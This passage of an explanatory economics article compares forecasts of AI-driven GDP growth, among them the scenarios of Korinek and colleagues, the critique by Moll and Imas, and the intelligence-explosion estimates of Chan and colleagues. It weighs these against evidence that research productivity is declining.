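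The gain per task is just as uncertain. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by TIME, estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth if they spread fully within ten years. Estimates from conversations with Claude imply that AI makes people about five times as productive at a task. Korinek and colleagues assume gains of only 35% to 57% for mid-2026, based on evidence from field trials and leading firms.

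The last row of the table bears most directly on whether harder research would prevent rapid growth. Korinek and colleagues use a return to research of 0.35, based on data from Bloom and colleagues. In the extreme scenario, research effort is 32% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but the increase by 2030 is only 0.6%. Almost all of the boom comes from machines taking over work that people already know how to do, so it doesn't depend on ideas becoming easier to find.

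The boom depends on AI becoming good enough, but Korinek and colleagues choose the path of AI's abilities rather than deriving it from research. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. More than one economist who reviewed the paper thought it might understate how much AI could speed up technology. The boom would also end eventually, because the model has no advanced robots and cognitive work makes up only 62% of tasks. AI does 30% of tasks in 2030, so that share could at most about double.

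### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The median member of each group expects substantial advances in AI by 2030, but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) similarly think that an explosion in abilities is already under way but that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4–5% as a reasonable baseline, while stressing that they are "not making a forecast". They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate that implies. Growth of 4.7% a year would double income in that time, while growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30.

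In their view, double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold at once. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on what machines produce rather than on personal care or scarce land. There must be buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in making it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain, and AI must automate research so thoroughly that technological progress becomes explosive.

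If each of the five conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But they aren't independent, since fast automation would encourage investment. The last condition also isn't always necessary, because the extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with hardly any contribution from new ideas. It would matter more for sustaining that growth than for reaching it.

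Many people who build AI expect more. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, while Princeton University gives his range as 10–20%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in a decade would require only 15% a year. AI researchers know the technology well, but they have a financial interest in it. Moll and Imas also suspect that these researchers extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy.

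Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Epoch AI's model GATE produces growth of 30% a year by 2035 with its default settings, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't personally expect such growth that soon. Epoch says growth in GATE may exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks, compared with 15.4% at the same level of automation in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. In simulations that RAND treats as an upper bound, AI able to replace workers completely adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth compared with AI that only assists them.

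| Forecaster | Forecast | Return to research | Bottlenecks | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | At most 0.07 points a year of extra TFP growth | AI has no effect on research | AI can help with 20% of tasks | 23% of those tasks within ten years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 2.5% growth | Left to each member | Left to each member | Left to each member |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% growth as a baseline | Doubt that automated research will make technology explode | Strong: messy jobs, personal services, scarce inputs | Long and variable delays |
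| Korinek and colleagues | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% growth in 2030 | 0.35 | σ = 0.5, and AI does no physical work | 20%, 40% or 60% of the tasks AI can affect |
| GATE | 30% growth by 2035 | 1.25 for software | Computing power sets the pace | AI automates most tasks within 20 years |
| Davidson (2021) | About 30% growth | High enough once machines can multiply | Weak once machines can replace people | Machines take over a growing share of work |
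| Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Douglas, as Moll and Imas interpret them | 10% to 100% growth | Automated research makes technology explode | Too weak to hold back GDP | Fast and throughout the economy |
| *AI 2027* | AI far surpasses people soon after 2027 | High enough for AI progress to accelerate | Too weak to stop the acceleration | AI companies use their own models at once |
| Chan and colleagues | AI progress could become ten times as fast | 1.2 to 1.9 for AI | Four, of uncertain strength | AI companies use their own models at once |

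Some of these people have bet on the outcome, and Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not be enough. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20%, so someone who thinks it fairly unlikely could still sensibly take that side.

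For a while, GDP figures may not help much to tell Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios apart, because they all start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think that the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, but that unrelated shocks could hide the early signs.

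### Would harder research slow AI itself?

The Foundation for American Innovation cites Bloom and colleagues' findings to question growth models without diminishing returns to research. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more open to continued acceleration in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. They list several possible sources of friction and say the effect could be negligible or substantial.

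One reason it might be small is that computing resources are growing quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar rises 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year. If research effort grew at that rate, with λ = 1 and the φ of −2 for the US economy, technology would rise with the cube root of research effort and so still more than double every year.

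That result depends on where the tenfold growth comes from. If spending stopped rising, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year and technology by 59%. If algorithms also stopped improving, technology would grow by only 14% a year. Rising difficulty could therefore slow progress only slightly while investment rises and algorithms improve quickly, but seriously afterwards. The calculation also assumes that research can use all this computing power without waiting for people or experiments.

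Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that such disputes rest largely on beliefs about the history of technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but expects a new one to take over each time and keep overall progress exponential. If today's approach to AI is one of those technologies, AI progress could slow as research gets harder, until someone finds a replacement, which may not happen in time. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

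Genewein and colleagues also think the current approach could reach its limits by the end of the decade. Even then, AI's existing abilities could become much cheaper to use. If costs fell fourfold a year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. GDP growth could then pick up after AI's abilities had stopped improving, although computing has led people to expect the opposite.

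### What Chan and colleagues conclude

Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, conclude that AI could compress years of AI progress into months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. They identify four frictions: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time.

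They think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about 18 months.

But by the earlier rule for φ = 0, a tenfold acceleration would require software to become 13 times as efficient if r is 1.9, and 100,000 times as efficient if r is 1.2. At the lower value, AI might well reach a ceiling before then.

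Chan and colleagues find less evidence on the other frictions. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. The supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, though AI researchers could create some of their own data by testing changes and observing the results. For hard-to-automate tasks, Chan and colleagues rely on the model by Davidson and colleagues rather than on empirical evidence. Nobody has measured how far slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more, would hold AI back.

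They judge that AI has not yet made research productive enough to trigger an explosion but is probably getting close. They base this on the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues and also take their estimates of r from earlier work, so they are interpreting existing evidence rather than independently confirming it.

### Fast growth when ideas get harder to find

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) lists four things that automating AI research might do: cause a singularity, make progress permanently faster, give it a single boost, or keep the existing trend going. The return to research, r, helps distinguish them, since it must be above 1 for AI to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If AI only replaces growth in staff or chips that companies can no longer afford, the existing trend may continue.

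Forecasters can therefore use the fall in research productivity to work out how strong the feedback has to be for growth to sustain itself. An r of about a third, the value for the whole US economy, is too low for automated research to sustain growth unless other inputs grow too. The fall in research productivity doesn't show how large the boost from automation would be before progress faded.

To see the difference, suppose research effort across the economy jumps once and then stays constant, with λ = 1 and initial growth of 2% a year. The table shows the level of technology ten years after the jump, given a starting level of 1.

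| Research effort | φ = −2 | φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Doubles | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| Rises a thousandfold | 8.4 | 201 |

Chan and colleagues think one company could run millions of AI researchers, roughly a thousand times the number of people it employs. With a thousandfold rise and φ = −2, technology would improve 8.4-fold in ten years, an average of 24% a year, but its growth rate would fall to 3.3% by the end of the decade. Predictions of explosive progress in the 2030s and predictions that it would not last could therefore both be right.

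The middle row applies if people must do half of the research and σ is 0.5, because even unlimited machine effort then only doubles total research effort. Technology ends up 11% higher than without AI if φ is −2, and 17% higher if φ is 0. With bottlenecks that tight, how quickly ideas get harder to find makes little difference over the next decade. Without them, even the pessimistic value of φ allows a burst of technological progress larger than any in economic history, though its effect on GDP would still depend on how quickly people adopted the new technology.
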